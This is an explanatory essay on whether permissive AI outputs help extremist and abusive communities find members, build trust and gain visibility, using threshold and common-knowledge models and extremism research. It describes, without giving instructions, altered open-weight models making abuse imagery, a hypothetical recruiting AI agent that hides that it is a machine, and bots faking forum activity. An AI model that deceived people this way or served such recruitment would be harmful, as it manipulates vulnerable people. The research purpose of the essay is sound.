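# Permissive AI Outputs and Coordination Among Would-Be Bad Actors

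## What the question asks and how groups coordinate

Generative AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, produce text, pictures, sound and code on request. Some of this material is useful to people who mean harm even though no law forbids it and no company rule blocks it, such as a fluent essay arguing that a minority is inferior, or any number of cruel jokes about that minority. A permissive output is material that an AI system readily produces because the law or the developer's policy allows it, or because nothing stops it. The question is whether permissive outputs help harmful communities (groups whose members support one another in abuse, violence, hatred or crime) form, recruit and make their norms acceptable in public.

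The question is whether permissive AI outputs help would-be bad actors coordinate, which means finding one another, coming to trust one another and settling on what to do. This is different from whether AI helps a criminal commit a crime. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write better letters to pensioners, the harm runs from one user to his victims, and an investigator could in principle measure it by asking how many more people he cheated than he would have without the tool. But suppose a few thousand people scattered across a country privately despise the same minority, each assuming that almost nobody agrees. One of them uses an image generator to make slick, lawful cartoons and posts them, and others share them. No single cartoon does much measurable injury, but each of those people may now have learned that the others exist, where they gather and what they dare to say. A test that only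 grades the answer to a single user's request will miss this effect.

### Lawful, allowed, or merely easy

"Permissive" can mean that an output is lawful, that the system's maker allows it, or only that it is easy to get. An output that fits one of these meanings often fits the others, but it doesn't have to.

AI models refuse many lawful requests. In 2024, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, gave chatbots 268 prompts about controversial but legal topics. The chatbots refused more than 40% of them, and about 25% when the researchers repeated the tests the following year, according to an article from the American free-speech group FIRE. The topics were legal both times, so the change came from the companies. The think tank's larger study (The Future of Free Speech, 2025) put 512 lawful but controversial prompts to eight leading models, and looked separately at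 what each company's policy permits and what its model does. Every model except DeepSeek's more readily argued a position in the abstract than wrote social media content for it. This difference matters for coordination because strangers are likely to see social media content.

An AI maker's rules can also change, or fail to change, while the law stays the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults, as Nolan reported in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (2025). Eleven months later, the plan had no launch date and the old restrictions still applied, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). A maker's rules can be looser than the law, too. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany and protected speech in the United States, so a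 company that applied American standards everywhere would allow some outputs that German law forbids.

People can also produce material that both the law and the maker forbid. Three of the eight systems the think tank tested, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, are open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters, and the maker cannot recall the copies. Licences often restrict how such models may be used, but they do not prevent people from running them on their own computers for forbidden purposes.

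Whether legality or ease of production matters more depends on what a group wants the material for. People can post lawful material openly on a mainstream platform under their own names, but they mostly can't do that with illegal material, however easy it was to make. For private use, ease is nearly all that matters, and the law is mainly a risk.

### What a harmful community has to do

A harmful community has at least four jobs to get done, and AI content need not affect them equally.

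- It has to find members. People with a condemned interest cannot easily ask around, since asking the wrong person may cost them a job, a marriage or their liberty.
- It has to build trust. Newcomers may be police officers, journalists, swindlers or merely careless.
- It has to agree on norms: what members may do, what they owe one another and whom they count as enemies.
- If it wants wider acceptance it also has to show itself in public, where outsiders and hidden sympathisers can see that it exists and roughly how big it is.

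These jobs conflict, because advertising for members exposes a group to infiltrators, while vetting everybody slows its growth. The structure of friendships matters as well. Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) notes that news travels slowly among people whose friends all know one another, because it keeps going round the same circle, yet empirical studies often find that such circles are better at acting together. Chwe's explanation is that people in a tight circle are more likely to know what their friends know. A flood of posts is a poor substitute for that knowledge, because a sympathiser may learn from it that a movement exists without gaining any reason to trust a particular member.

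### Common knowledge

Chwe's explanation rests on common knowledge, a concept from philosophy and game theory. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This matters whenever people want to act only if others act too. A leaflet that reads "come on Friday" does little to persuade someone who would join a protest only if it were large enough to make arrest unlikely. She also needs to know that others got the leaflet and are confident enough about everyone else to turn up.

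Chwe illustrates the point with two colleagues on a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them to get off and have a drink. Each wants to go, but only with the other. If one of them cannot tell whether the other heard, he stays on the bus. If he sees her look up but cannot tell whether she saw him do the same, he may still stay on. The plan can fail even when both heard the invitation, because neither can be sure the other will get off.

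*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* reports an experiment that tested something close to this. Participants could work alone for a certain profit or choose to work with a partner for a potentially higher one, which they would receive only if the partner made the same choice. More chose to work with a partner when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both than when a messenger told each of them, or when each learned the payoffs separately. CASBS, a social-science centre at Stanford University, describes a field study by a researcher named Arias that used a radio soap opera about violence against women. In that study, the soap opera changed villagers' attitudes when they heard it over a loudspeaker or at a meeting, but not significantly when they heard it alone at home.

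Chwe draws the political corollary that censors tend to crack down hardest on public communication. This applies a little awkwardly to AI, because a chatbot answers one person in private. However vile the answer, that person learns nothing from it about who else holds the view. It adds nothing to common knowledge until somebody posts it where people can see that others are seeing it too. If permissive outputs help groups coordinate, most of the help probably comes from that posting, which usually happens on a platform the chatbot's developer doesn't run.

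### Hidden preferences

People also misread each other because they lie in public about what they want, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), Kuran used it to explain why revolutions take nearly everyone by surprise. In September 1977, sixteen months before Iran's monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted that it could succeed. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran later argued that East Europeans who hid their dislike of communist rule before the 1989 revolutions had likewise misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a revolt.

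The 1989 model is simple enough to set out. Let *x*, between 0 and 1, be a person's private preference, where 0 means full agreement with the established order and 1 full agreement with the opposition. Let *S* be the share of society that the person expects to side publicly with the opposition, weighted by people's influence. Siding with either camp brings a reputational reward that grows with the size of the camp: *F(S)* for the opposition and *f(1 − S)* for the government. On top of that comes a reward for integrity, *N*, which is larger the closer a person's public stance is to the private one. The person sides openly with the opposition when

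*F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)*.

As *S* rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so people with milder and milder private sympathies declare them publicly. The reputational reward includes the "camaraderie, social support, and a sense of importance" that Kuran writes members of a movement give each other.

Kuran was writing about governments and revolutions, but his inequality holds whichever side deserves to win. The same reasoning applies to a social norm against racism, with the norm in place of the government and people who would like to break it in place of the opposition. Two features of the model matter for AI. First, *S* is an expectation, so anything that makes a camp look bigger can change behaviour before any real person has changed sides. Second, *x* is fixed, so in this model visible content brings out sympathies people already have but does not create new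 ones. A society with few hidden sympathisers therefore has less to fear from such content.

### The threshold model

Each person in Kuran's model who might switch does so at some value of *S*. Granovetter had already built a model around a similar number, which he called a threshold, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will too, the point at which the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs. Granovetter's running example is a riot, where the danger of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he also meant the model to cover strikes, voting, migration and the spread of new habits.

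Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. A newspaper would describe a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, even though the crowds are almost identical.

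Granovetter's crowds contain no fakes, but suppose the second crowd also included one fake participant, such as a machine-made post that everybody takes for a person's. When the instigator acts, onlookers now count two participants. Both people with threshold 2 join, which makes four visible participants and satisfies thresholds 3 and 4. The cascade then continues to the hundredth person.

Everyone in the first crowd joined, but the outcome changes if people have heard about fakes and count each visible act as half. The instigator still acts, but that act counts for only 0.5, so the person with threshold 1 does not join, and neither does anyone else.

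| Thresholds in the crowd | What onlookers count | Real people who act |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | Each act as one | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | Each act as one | 1 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | Each act as one, plus one fake | 100 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | Each act as half | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | Each act as half, plus ten fakes | 11 |

The last row combines the two changes. When people count everything at half, ten fakes get eleven real people to act, and it takes 99 fakes to get all 100 to act. Fakes can make up for the suspicion they cause, but it takes about one more fake for each extra person.

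Giving different acts different weights is not a large departure from Granovetter's original model, which let friends count double. Someone with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100 stays out. But if 20 of the crowd are his friends and 15 of them are rioting, the proportion he perceives becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins. Suspicion reduces an act's weight instead of increasing it as friendship does.

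The evenly spaced crowd is about as fragile as a crowd can be, because the result depends on one person in a hundred. Any discount, even one per cent, would stop the riot at the instigator. Under Granovetter's general rule, *r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]*, the proportion acting at the next moment is the proportion whose thresholds the present crowd already meets, and the process settles when this proportion stops changing. He applied the rule to a less contrived crowd, whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. While the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, stays below about 12.2, no more than about six people riot. Just above that point, the number jumps to nearly 100.

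Both changes have similar effects with the bell curve. With a standard deviation of 15, almost everyone joins, but only about eight do if people count each act as half. With a standard deviation of 12, just short of the jump, about four people act, and adding one fake brings in nearly everybody. With a standard deviation of 10, about one person acts with or without the fake. A few fakes make a large difference only in a group already close to tipping, and outsiders cannot easily tell which groups those are.

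Real people also don't follow their thresholds this strictly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020), Macy and Evtushenko replaced the fixed trigger with a probability, so that people occasionally act too early or fail to act when their threshold is met. A little of this noise made outcomes depend much less on the exact make-up of the crowd. It could also start a cascade in a group that had too few instigators. One missing or fake participant should therefore matter less in a real group than in the table.

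### Whether people count the fakes

The model leaves open whether onlookers mistake machine-made posts for human ones, and whether suspicion makes them discount what they see. There is some evidence for both. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers labelled AI-altered posts as human 275 times and as AI 276 times, which is no better than chance. They labelled human-written posts as human three times as often as AI, so their default was to assume a person had written them. The study used AI-altered posts, and text that a machine wrote from scratch might be easier or harder to spot.

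Artificial accounts can help a behaviour spread as well as inflate a group's apparent size. In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (2025), Feng, Hitz and colleagues gave language models the same choices about energy policies and messaging apps that human subjects had faced, and found that the models joined in when fewer others had done so. In simulated networks where agents running on the old GPT-3.5 model made up a fifth of the members, support for the policies was 1.14 times as high as in all-human networks, and adoption of the apps was 2.22 times as high. Neither choice carries any stigma, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in harmful groups. The simulations also assume that people give artificial neighbours the same weight as human ones, and Feng and colleagues note that the spread could weaken if people recognised artificial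 endorsements and discounted them.

People probably discount AI outputs to some extent. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews research in which readers trusted AI-written text less when they believed human and machine writing were mixed, as they now are on most of the internet. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), Oda, Makovi and colleagues gave Reddit users small awards from either an account that looked human or one that was plainly a bot. Recipients were more likely to write back to the apparent human. Neither account's awards made recipients more active, which suggests that an easily given signal of approval may do very little.

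People also suspect real users of being bots. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) analyzes more than a million checks that members of the public ran on Twitter accounts through a bot-detection service between 2020 and 2023. They mostly checked established accounts, with a median age of nearly four years, compared with two years for Twitter accounts in general. Accounts that several people checked tended to look more automated, so the suspicion had some basis. But a movement whose genuine members post a lot can expect some onlookers to dismiss them as bots.

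None of these studies measured thresholds in a harmful community, so the size of the discount there is unknown. The need for common knowledge probably makes it larger, because even someone who is sure that a post is genuine may doubt that others believe it and hesitate to rely on them. A large discount would also have drawbacks for the public. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns that groups of AI personas can manufacture an apparent consensus, and that collapsing trust can drive people into closed channels. Such channels are poorly suited to displaying strength but quite good for vetting members.

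### Where opinions divide

Under the same model, then, AI content can help or hinder a harmful group's coordination, depending on how close the group is to tipping and how much people believe what they see. Some argue that permissive outputs make harmful groups easier to form, because lawful, visible material that is easy to produce helps hidden sympathisers notice one another and makes speaking up less risky. Sceptics reply that such groups have long had more propaganda than they could use, and instead lack trust, commitment and safety from the police. Others expect permissive tools to make groups less necessary, because people can get from a machine what they once needed from each other.

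## The case that permissive outputs make harmful groups easier to form

Many of the people who think permissive outputs help harmful groups form deal with such groups in their work, whether in child protection, counter-terrorism research, or trust and safety, the field that writes and enforces the rules of online platforms. Their argument need not assume a dramatic effect. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, writes that AI is more likely to have the "subtler" effect of lowering the barriers to propaganda and recruitment, and that it will not transform terrorism overnight.

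In the strongest version of the argument, someone uses an ordinary AI tool to make a funny picture that breaks no law, and posts it publicly. A stranger who vaguely sympathizes with its message laughs, reads the comments and finds people who feel as he does. He makes a picture of his own. The others praise it and show him how to make better ones, and soon he is teaching newcomers. If his sister asks about the pictures, he can say he was only joking. After a few hundred of them, their cruelty no longer shocks him, and he follows a link to a private channel where the members are serious. Researchers have observed some of these steps and inferred the rest.

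### What trust and safety staff report

In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) report what they heard from 43 practitioners from 15 countries. The team, most of whom work at Google, held five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025, one each on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Participants described memorable experiences with generative AI, heard a short introduction to the technology, discussed how attackers might use it, and predicted what would change in the next year or two. They finished by writing optimistic stories about using AI for defence. Four researchers then searched the transcripts, cards and video for common themes.

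Participants said extremists are learning to share material that doesn't break platform rules, or that moderation tools don't flag. Much of it is entertaining, such as memes, anime and jokes about attacks. One participant had seen accounts use AI-made anime to promote a fairly typical propaganda line, and said the posts got more likes than anything else from affiliated accounts. According to Kelley and colleagues, people often design such material to lead viewers off the large platforms to more specific terrorist content, tools or communities, "providing an escalation path for recruitment".

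This testimony comes from people who see a great deal of harmful material, but only eight of them attended the workshop on violent extremism. The team invited people it knew of or had connections to, and held the sessions in Google offices. Kelley and colleagues warn that the design may have framed what participants said and that the findings are not representative. Practitioners also mostly see the cases that go wrong, and have less reason to notice viewers who laugh and scroll on. The study is good evidence that such material exists and that some of it directs viewers to closed spaces, but it does not measure how many people follow.

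### Finding the group in the open

Groups can post lawful material publicly, where newcomers may find it. Violence Prevention Network's *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026) describes public far-right, Islamist and conspiracist Instagram accounts that post images presumably made with AI. One conspiracist account had more than 410,000 followers. Some of the accounts' images and videos show a large resistance movement. The German organisation's monitors argue that cheap, professional-looking pictures make it easier for extremists to look like "a significant movement". In Kuran's model, that would raise *S*, the group's expected support. The monitors did not test whether the pictures made viewers think the movement was bigger.

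The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism, came closer to observing how a newcomer discovers such material. ISD's *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026) covers six months of observing low-quality AI videos that celebrate jihadist attackers. The videos' makers often took popular templates, such as one that puts the user in the stands at a football match, and replaced the user with an attacker. The researchers found 150 videos from 71 TikTok accounts, which had more than 5.4 million views in total. The researchers' own accounts followed nobody and liked nothing, but TikTok began recommending similar videos after they had watched five. The AI tools were more permissive than TikTok, where all 71 accounts had disappeared by the day ISD published.

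People who encounter a group in public do not necessarily join it, though. In *Stranger Danger!*, Russo, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) used Reddit data from 2016 to 2020 to test whether contact with members leads outsiders to join. They studied three communities that Reddit later banned: one of self-described "involuntary celibates", one of Donald Trump's supporters and one of feminists hostile to trans women. They matched each outsider who had received a member's reply to a comment elsewhere on Reddit with a similar user who had not, and checked whether either posted in the community within eight weeks. A reply raised the chance of joining by up to 4.2 percentage points. For ordinary communities about basketball, climate change and a video game, the effect was very small or not significant.

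This is the best evidence that open contact brings newcomers in, but it has two weaknesses. A single comment counted as joining, so the figure may include people who turned up to argue. That could partly explain why toxic replies drew in more people than civil ones. The contact was also a personal reply from a member, which is quite different from a picture someone scrolls past.

Evidence on content itself is weaker. *DarkGram* (2024), a study of criminal Telegram channels, found that channels with posts forwarded more than 100 times in a week grew by a median of 27.4%, compared with 12.1% for the others. Forwarding may have brought in followers, but channels growing for other reasons would also have more people to forward their posts.

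### Something to make together

People who have found each other need a reason to stay, and making things gives them one. *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025) describes members of an anonymous politics board who share AI images, compare image generators and pass around guides to tuning them.

The same habits appear among people who make sexual images of children. That material is illegal almost everywhere, so it counts as a permissive output only in the sense that nothing stops an altered open-weight model from producing it. Anglia Ruskin University's *AI-generated child abuse images are a growing threat* and WeProtect Global Alliance's *AI-produced child sexual abuse material* both report that Anglia Ruskin researchers read a year of discussions on hidden forums and found members calling the makers "artists". The makers were not experts and had taught themselves from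 tutorials that members shared. A child-safety participant in the Google-led workshops described offenders working together on models and giving one another technical tips.

Researchers have directly observed trading, praise and teaching, but they have only inferred that these activities hold a group together and that people who join for the pictures stay for the social contact. The inference is plausible because hobby clubs work this way, but planning a crime with a stranger takes much more trust than swapping tips with one.

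ISD found that shared material can also connect people who disagree. Supporters of Islamic State and al-Qaeda, fans of attackers who killed Christians, and trolls with no fixed ideology reshared one another's videos and met in the comments. They shared a delight in violence. The people who made the videos revelled in past attacks but did not call for new ones, so they had found one another without agreeing on anything to do.

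### Cover, repetition and the way in

A lawful joke also gives its sharer social cover, meaning a respectable reason that reduces the social penalty for expressing a condemned view. Workshop participants complained that they could not easily tell an extremist from someone who reposts a funny clip without understanding it. Others described pictures that look innocent to most people but that followers recognise at once. These accounts are evidence that practitioners find such posts hard to classify, but it would take experiments on public speech to establish whether the ambiguity also protects people in front of friends and employers.

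There is less evidence that repetition dulls people's reactions. In *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot*, Pugnana (2026) examined AI cartoons in which carrots and potatoes torture and kill one another, some of them modelled on Islamic State propaganda or drug-cartel killings. Pugnana argues that constant exposure weakens viewers' emotional boundaries and pushes them towards more extreme material. That may be right, but the study covered only the videos and the comments under them, and did not measure viewers' reactions before and after exposure. The comments are more informative, because in them users explained to one another where the imagery came from, in threads Pugnana calls "communication hubs". A viewer who reads such a thread learns that other people understood the reference and that they realise he might have understood it too, which is a small step towards common knowledge.

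People who adopted an extreme ideology often say they first encountered it on an ordinary platform. *Why I Took the Blackpill* (2026) analyses posts by people who came to believe that unattractive men are doomed to loneliness. Most of those who said where they discovered the idea named social media, particularly YouTube. But these accounts come only from converts, so they can't show what share of viewers were converted. ISD's *TikTok and the mainstreaming of the True Crime Community* (2026) reports that a violent fandom reached wider audiences after moving from Tumblr to TikTok, and that attacks linked to it rose sharply over the same period. The timing fits the argument, but other things may have caused the rise.

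### What agents might add

Recruiters can seek people out, while posts and comment threads reach only those who happen to come across them. *When AI Agents Recruit* (Yeo, 2026), an article for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, describes three ways AI may make extremist outreach easier.

- **Translation.** In the early 2010s an Indonesian ideologue made his name by translating jihadist works from Arabic in prison, and the translations inspired many Indonesians to pledge allegiance to Islamic State. In August 2023 a media outlet that supports Islamic State appears to have used AI to transcribe and translate the announcement of its leader's death.
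- **Media generation.** Islamic State's polished magazines and videos attracted many recruits. Its propagandists have since used deepfake newsreaders to present broadcasts in several languages.
- **Conversation.** A Malaysian recruiter won followers in 2015 and 2016 by chatting with them informally on Facebook and Telegram. One man can do only so much of that, while a chatbot could keep up any number of conversations.

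Extremists have already tried the first two. On conversation, Yeo concedes that there is "currently no evidence of the organised use of chatbots for radicalisation". The article's examples are a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II and two teenagers whom Singapore detained in 2024. Yeo judges that in each case a chatbot reinforced beliefs the person already held. These cases are poor evidence about how groups form, because each person was talking to a chatbot rather than a group. However, participants in the workshops said that extremists already run recruitment bots. Both accounts could be true if the bots are few and amateurish, but neither includes figures.

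Yeo worries more about AI agents, which can plan a task, use digital tools and divide the work among sub-agents. An "agentic proselytiser" would look for vulnerable people, approach them under an invented identity, keep each conversation going and eventually lead them to a private group. Every message it sent might be lawful small talk. Yeo expects agents to increase the number of people a recruiter can reach, but not to change how radicalisation works. Agents still lack a credible way to make first contact, which requires accounts on social platforms. Yeo therefore wants laws against unsolicited contact by agents, and safeguards that stop agents from opening accounts or posing as people.

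The Reddit results give some reason to think first contact matters, since a single reply from a member was associated with more people joining. But people wrote those replies, and Oda and colleagues' experiment with awards suggests that an agent would do better if it hid that it was an AI.

### Memes and forums before AI

All of this could happen before generative AI, and much of it did. The Reddit data end in January 2020. Far-right groups were spreading memes long before AI could generate them, and ISD notes that Islamic State supporters were already making SpongeBob memes in 2021. The case therefore depends on AI's marginal effect, meaning how much it adds to what people could already do.

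Proponents reply that AI has changed the cost and volume of harmful content and the skill needed to make it. One workshop participant recalled that a convincing fake once took Photoshop, expertise and time, and another said that AI is much cheaper than renting a troll farm. A child-safety participant reported that workloads sometimes grew by a couple of hundred per cent a year while resources stayed the same. An extremism specialist claimed more modestly that AI changes the speed and ease of propaganda but not "the entire paradigm".

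The reply works better for some parts of the argument than for others. More volume helps a group only if people notice the extra material and believe it. The elections experts in the same workshops thought AI might have only a modest effect, because the internet was already full of harmful content. The point about skill even weakens part of the mechanism. Makers earn praise and pupils because good pictures are hard to make, so if tools improve until anyone can make one, makers will have little to be admired for or to teach. One offender has already predicted video tools that need no skill at all, according to Police Professional's *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*.

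The money and effort AI saves probably matter most to groups that started with few resources. Islamic State already had translators and a media operation. AI now gives a rough version of both to a dozen sympathisers who cannot read Arabic or draw.

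## The case that a shortage of content was never the obstacle

Sceptics can accept that AI helps a dozen sympathisers produce a passable magazine and still doubt that it will bring them recruits. In their view, harmful groups have rarely lacked things to say. They lack trustworthy people who will take risks for them, and AI-generated propaganda doesn't provide those people. This view is common among scholars of terrorism, who remember earlier predicted threats that did not materialise. Barack Obama, for example, warned in 2009 that terrorists might attack with a few keystrokes. By May 2026, nobody had confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, though terrorists had killed many people with knives and vehicles in the meantime.

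### What a tool lets people do

The sceptics borrow the psychologist James J. Gibson's idea of an affordance, which is something that an object or place allows a particular creature to do. A tree may provide one animal with food and another with an escape from predators. Affordances depend on the user as well as the object, and the designer's intentions don't determine them. In the 1970s, the Provisional IRA discovered that a Swiss-made timer, meant to remind drivers when their parking meters would run out, was also cheap and reliable in bombs.

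People can also be wrong about what a tool lets them do, as when a handle on a push door leads people to pull. Theorists call this a false affordance, and the sceptics in effect suspect that AI propaganda is one. It looks like a way to recruit to both propagandists and the analysts watching them, but it may mostly produce more propaganda.

Groups may also choose not to use something AI really can do for them. Baele and Brace (2024), in *AI Extremism*, argue that use depends mainly on whether a technology fits the group's values and whether the group expects the benefits to exceed the costs and risks. Baele and Brace worry about AI more than the sceptics do, but if they are right about what drives adoption, a list of what extremists could do with AI is a poor forecast of what extremists will do.

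### Capability, availability and effect

Sceptics use three tests, which they condensed from two older checklists of what attracts violent groups to a technology. Nobody has validated the checklists against data, so the tests are more useful for organising evidence than for making predictions.

Capability covers both what a technology can do and what its users believe it can do. AI easily meets this criterion for propaganda, which it makes faster and cheaper to produce. For research on targets, sceptics think AI mainly speeds up work that people could already do online, and that its invented facts may mislead its users. They think it conceivable that chatbots could radicalise strangers, but say nobody has shown how to automate a process that depends so much on circumstances and other people.

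Availability is how easily a group can get and use the technology. AI rates well on this measure too, because many tools are free or cheap and need little skill. The main exceptions are places with little internet access. In 2025, only about 13% of people in Chad and fewer than 20% in Mozambique were online, and both countries face severe terrorist threats.

Sceptics think AI does worst on effect, meaning what the technology achieves physically and in people's minds. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) found little evidence that terrorist material had surged online, that it was reaching new kinds of people more effectively, or that AI-made propaganda resonated more with its audience. Islamic State's Afghan branch drew attention with AI newsreaders in 2024, but they did not become an established method. Between January and May 2025, AI content appeared in only about 2% of X posts by a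 range of British far-right groups and personalities.

That 2% figure is old, and image and video tools have improved a lot since then. It also measures posts rather than views, so it would understate the reach of a few widely viewed pictures.

Wells's comparison with organised crime is harder to dismiss. Criminals took up AI faster than terrorists and with clearer results, particularly in fraud. Both had access to the same free, simple tools, and Wells doubts that moderators are stopping AI-made terrorist content when they struggle to stop ordinary terrorist content. Wells suggests that criminals' lack of ideological scruples may be part of the explanation. AI-written messages may also be more useful to fraudsters, who need a stranger to believe them only long enough to send money. Better messages are much less help to a violent movement, which needs people to come back, take risks and keep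 quiet.

### Why more propaganda may not bring more members

People often join violent groups through someone they know. IBTimes UK's *Boko Haram terrorists 'recruited by friends and family', not imams* describes a study of 119 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group. Friends and family had often recruited them, contrary to the belief that clerics did so in mosques and Islamic schools. Unlike a video, a friend can assure the newcomer that the group is genuine and assure the group that the newcomer is not an informer. Subrahmanian notes that terrorist recruiters often use face-to-face meetings to strengthen the commitment of people they first reached on social media. Even the Reddit study that supports the opposing case measured the effect of a personal reply from a member.

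Evidence from Nigerian villages is a poor guide to how teenagers behave on TikTok, though. The fans of jihadist videos whom ISD observed did not need a personal introduction. The argument from personal ties is therefore strongest for groups that demand a lot of their members, and weak for loose scenes where taking part involves little more than liking posts.

Communications technology has changed recruitment before. Broekaert and Clarke note in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that extremists built entire recruitment pipelines on social media and chat applications before the platforms had moderation teams. Even sceptics say that terrorists quickly adopt new means of communication. But social media put strangers in touch with one another, which an image generator doesn't do because it only produces more content.

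Sceptics also doubt that the extra material persuades many people. Media research has found that people overlook most messages, interpret the rest through what they already believe, and talk them over with people they know. Earlier theories had assumed that a message worked on anyone who received it. Sceptics add that fears about micro-targeting, which uses personal data to tailor messages to very small audiences, have been greatly exaggerated. Broekaert and Clarke disagree, citing several studies in which AI-enabled political micro-targeting was effective and could work at scale. They think Islamic State is highly likely to try it. Both sides could be right, since shifting a voter's opinion is much easier than getting someone to join a terrorist group.

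However, in Kuran's model a group can coordinate without persuading anyone. Evidence that propaganda rarely changes minds is a good answer to fears of mass radicalisation, but it does not weaken the argument that visible content helps hidden sympathisers notice one another.

The argument about attention also applies to coordination, because sympathisers cannot learn anything from a post they never see. The economist Herbert Simon observed in 1971 that an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Suppose a platform has 100,000 posts, 100 of them from an extremist group, and users' million daily views are spread evenly across them. The group gets 1,000 views a day, or ten per post. If AI lets everyone post ten times as much, the group still gets 1,000 views, but only one per post. If the group alone posts ten times as much, its views rise to about 9,900. Posting more brings the group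 more views only if its output grows faster than everyone else's.

Real platforms spread attention unevenly. TikTok soon began recommending jihadist videos to ISD's accounts, so these videos probably compete mostly with one another for viewers who already like them. Those viewers may well have wanted more videos than people could make by hand. The argument from scarce attention is stronger for the general public than for an audience an algorithm has already found.

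A group's opponents gain the same tools. Subrahmanian expects AI to help governments translate intercepted calls and connect scattered records, and doubts that terrorist groups can match the expertise of the big platforms. Meta alone claims to have nearly 40,000 people working on safety and security. Baele and Brace add that a group's enemies could make its forum unusable by flooding it with synthetic posts. But having the same tools doesn't guarantee that opponents can cancel out a group's gains. The jihadist accounts that ISD found on TikTok disappeared only after their videos had drawn millions of views.

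### What a group risks by using AI

Using AI can also damage a group's standing with its own supporters. Baele and Brace call one such danger the legitimacy hazard: a group or preacher may lose authority when followers discover that a machine produced work they had credited to a person. They call another authenticity depletion, in which a group relies so heavily on synthetic material that it starts to look hollow. One difference is that a single exposure could ruin a cleric, while a group might lose its authenticity gradually even if it never hid its use of AI. Some sceptics find the two dangers hard to tell apart.

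The risk to legitimacy should be greatest for jihadist groups, because the authority of their religious rulings depends on the learning of whoever issues them. Sara Harmouch, a terrorism researcher, writes in Asia Times that some posts on al-Qaeda-linked channels called reliance on AI for religious research a sign of ignorance. According to Broekaert and Clarke, Islamic State supporters argued in 2024 over whether they could use tools trained on unbelievers' data. The supporters later blurred the faces of AI newsreaders, apparently to respect a ban on imitating God's creatures.

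In June 2025, the magazine of Islamic State's Afghan branch declared AI a personal religious duty for every Muslim, then withdrew the declaration, reportedly after other jihadist groups ridiculed it. This is weaker evidence for the hazard than it seems. The rivals may have been mocking the declaration as bad religious law, and the editors kept promoting AI anyway. They left the magazine's practical advice in place and published more in the next issue. Broekaert and Clarke ran a passage urging readers to adopt AI through a detection tool, which classified it as entirely machine-written.

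Baele and Brace expected groups like Islamic State to leave religious rulings and poetry to people, and to use AI for magazines and supporters' social media posts. A year later, Wells found that most of Islamic State's AI material came from supporters rather than official accounts, which roughly fits that expectation. Baele and Brace also think a group that is losing ground will take more risks with AI.

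Far-right meme-makers have less authority to lose. Their pictures often circulate without an author's name, and people don't look to memes for religious rulings. During and after the Dublin riots of November 2023, far-right accounts shared AI images that were obviously fake. Baele and Brace explain that the images were meant to glorify the rioters and raise morale, so they did not need to fool anyone. Wells found AI propaganda more widespread on the far right than among jihadists, as the legitimacy hazard would predict. This difference is more striking because, according to research that Broekaert and Clarke cite, racist extremists tend to distrust technology companies, while jihadists generally treat technology as morally neutral.

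Meme-makers are more exposed to authenticity depletion, because they want to know that real people share their jokes. In 2022, an engineer trained a language model on posts from a racist message board and had a bot post its output there. Real users were puzzled by the board's sudden popularity. Baele and Brace see the episode as proof that fake posts can make a forum look busier, which may attract newcomers. But members who learn about the fakes may start to wonder which other members are real and discount one another's posts.

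### What researchers could not see

Much of the sceptical case rests on researchers having looked for evidence and not found it. Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’* reports that Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, considered the threat from generative AI "purely theoretical" without more evidence of its use. But terrorists hide much of what they do. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) points out that researchers had mostly inferred such groups' use of AI from traces in online forums and Telegram channels.

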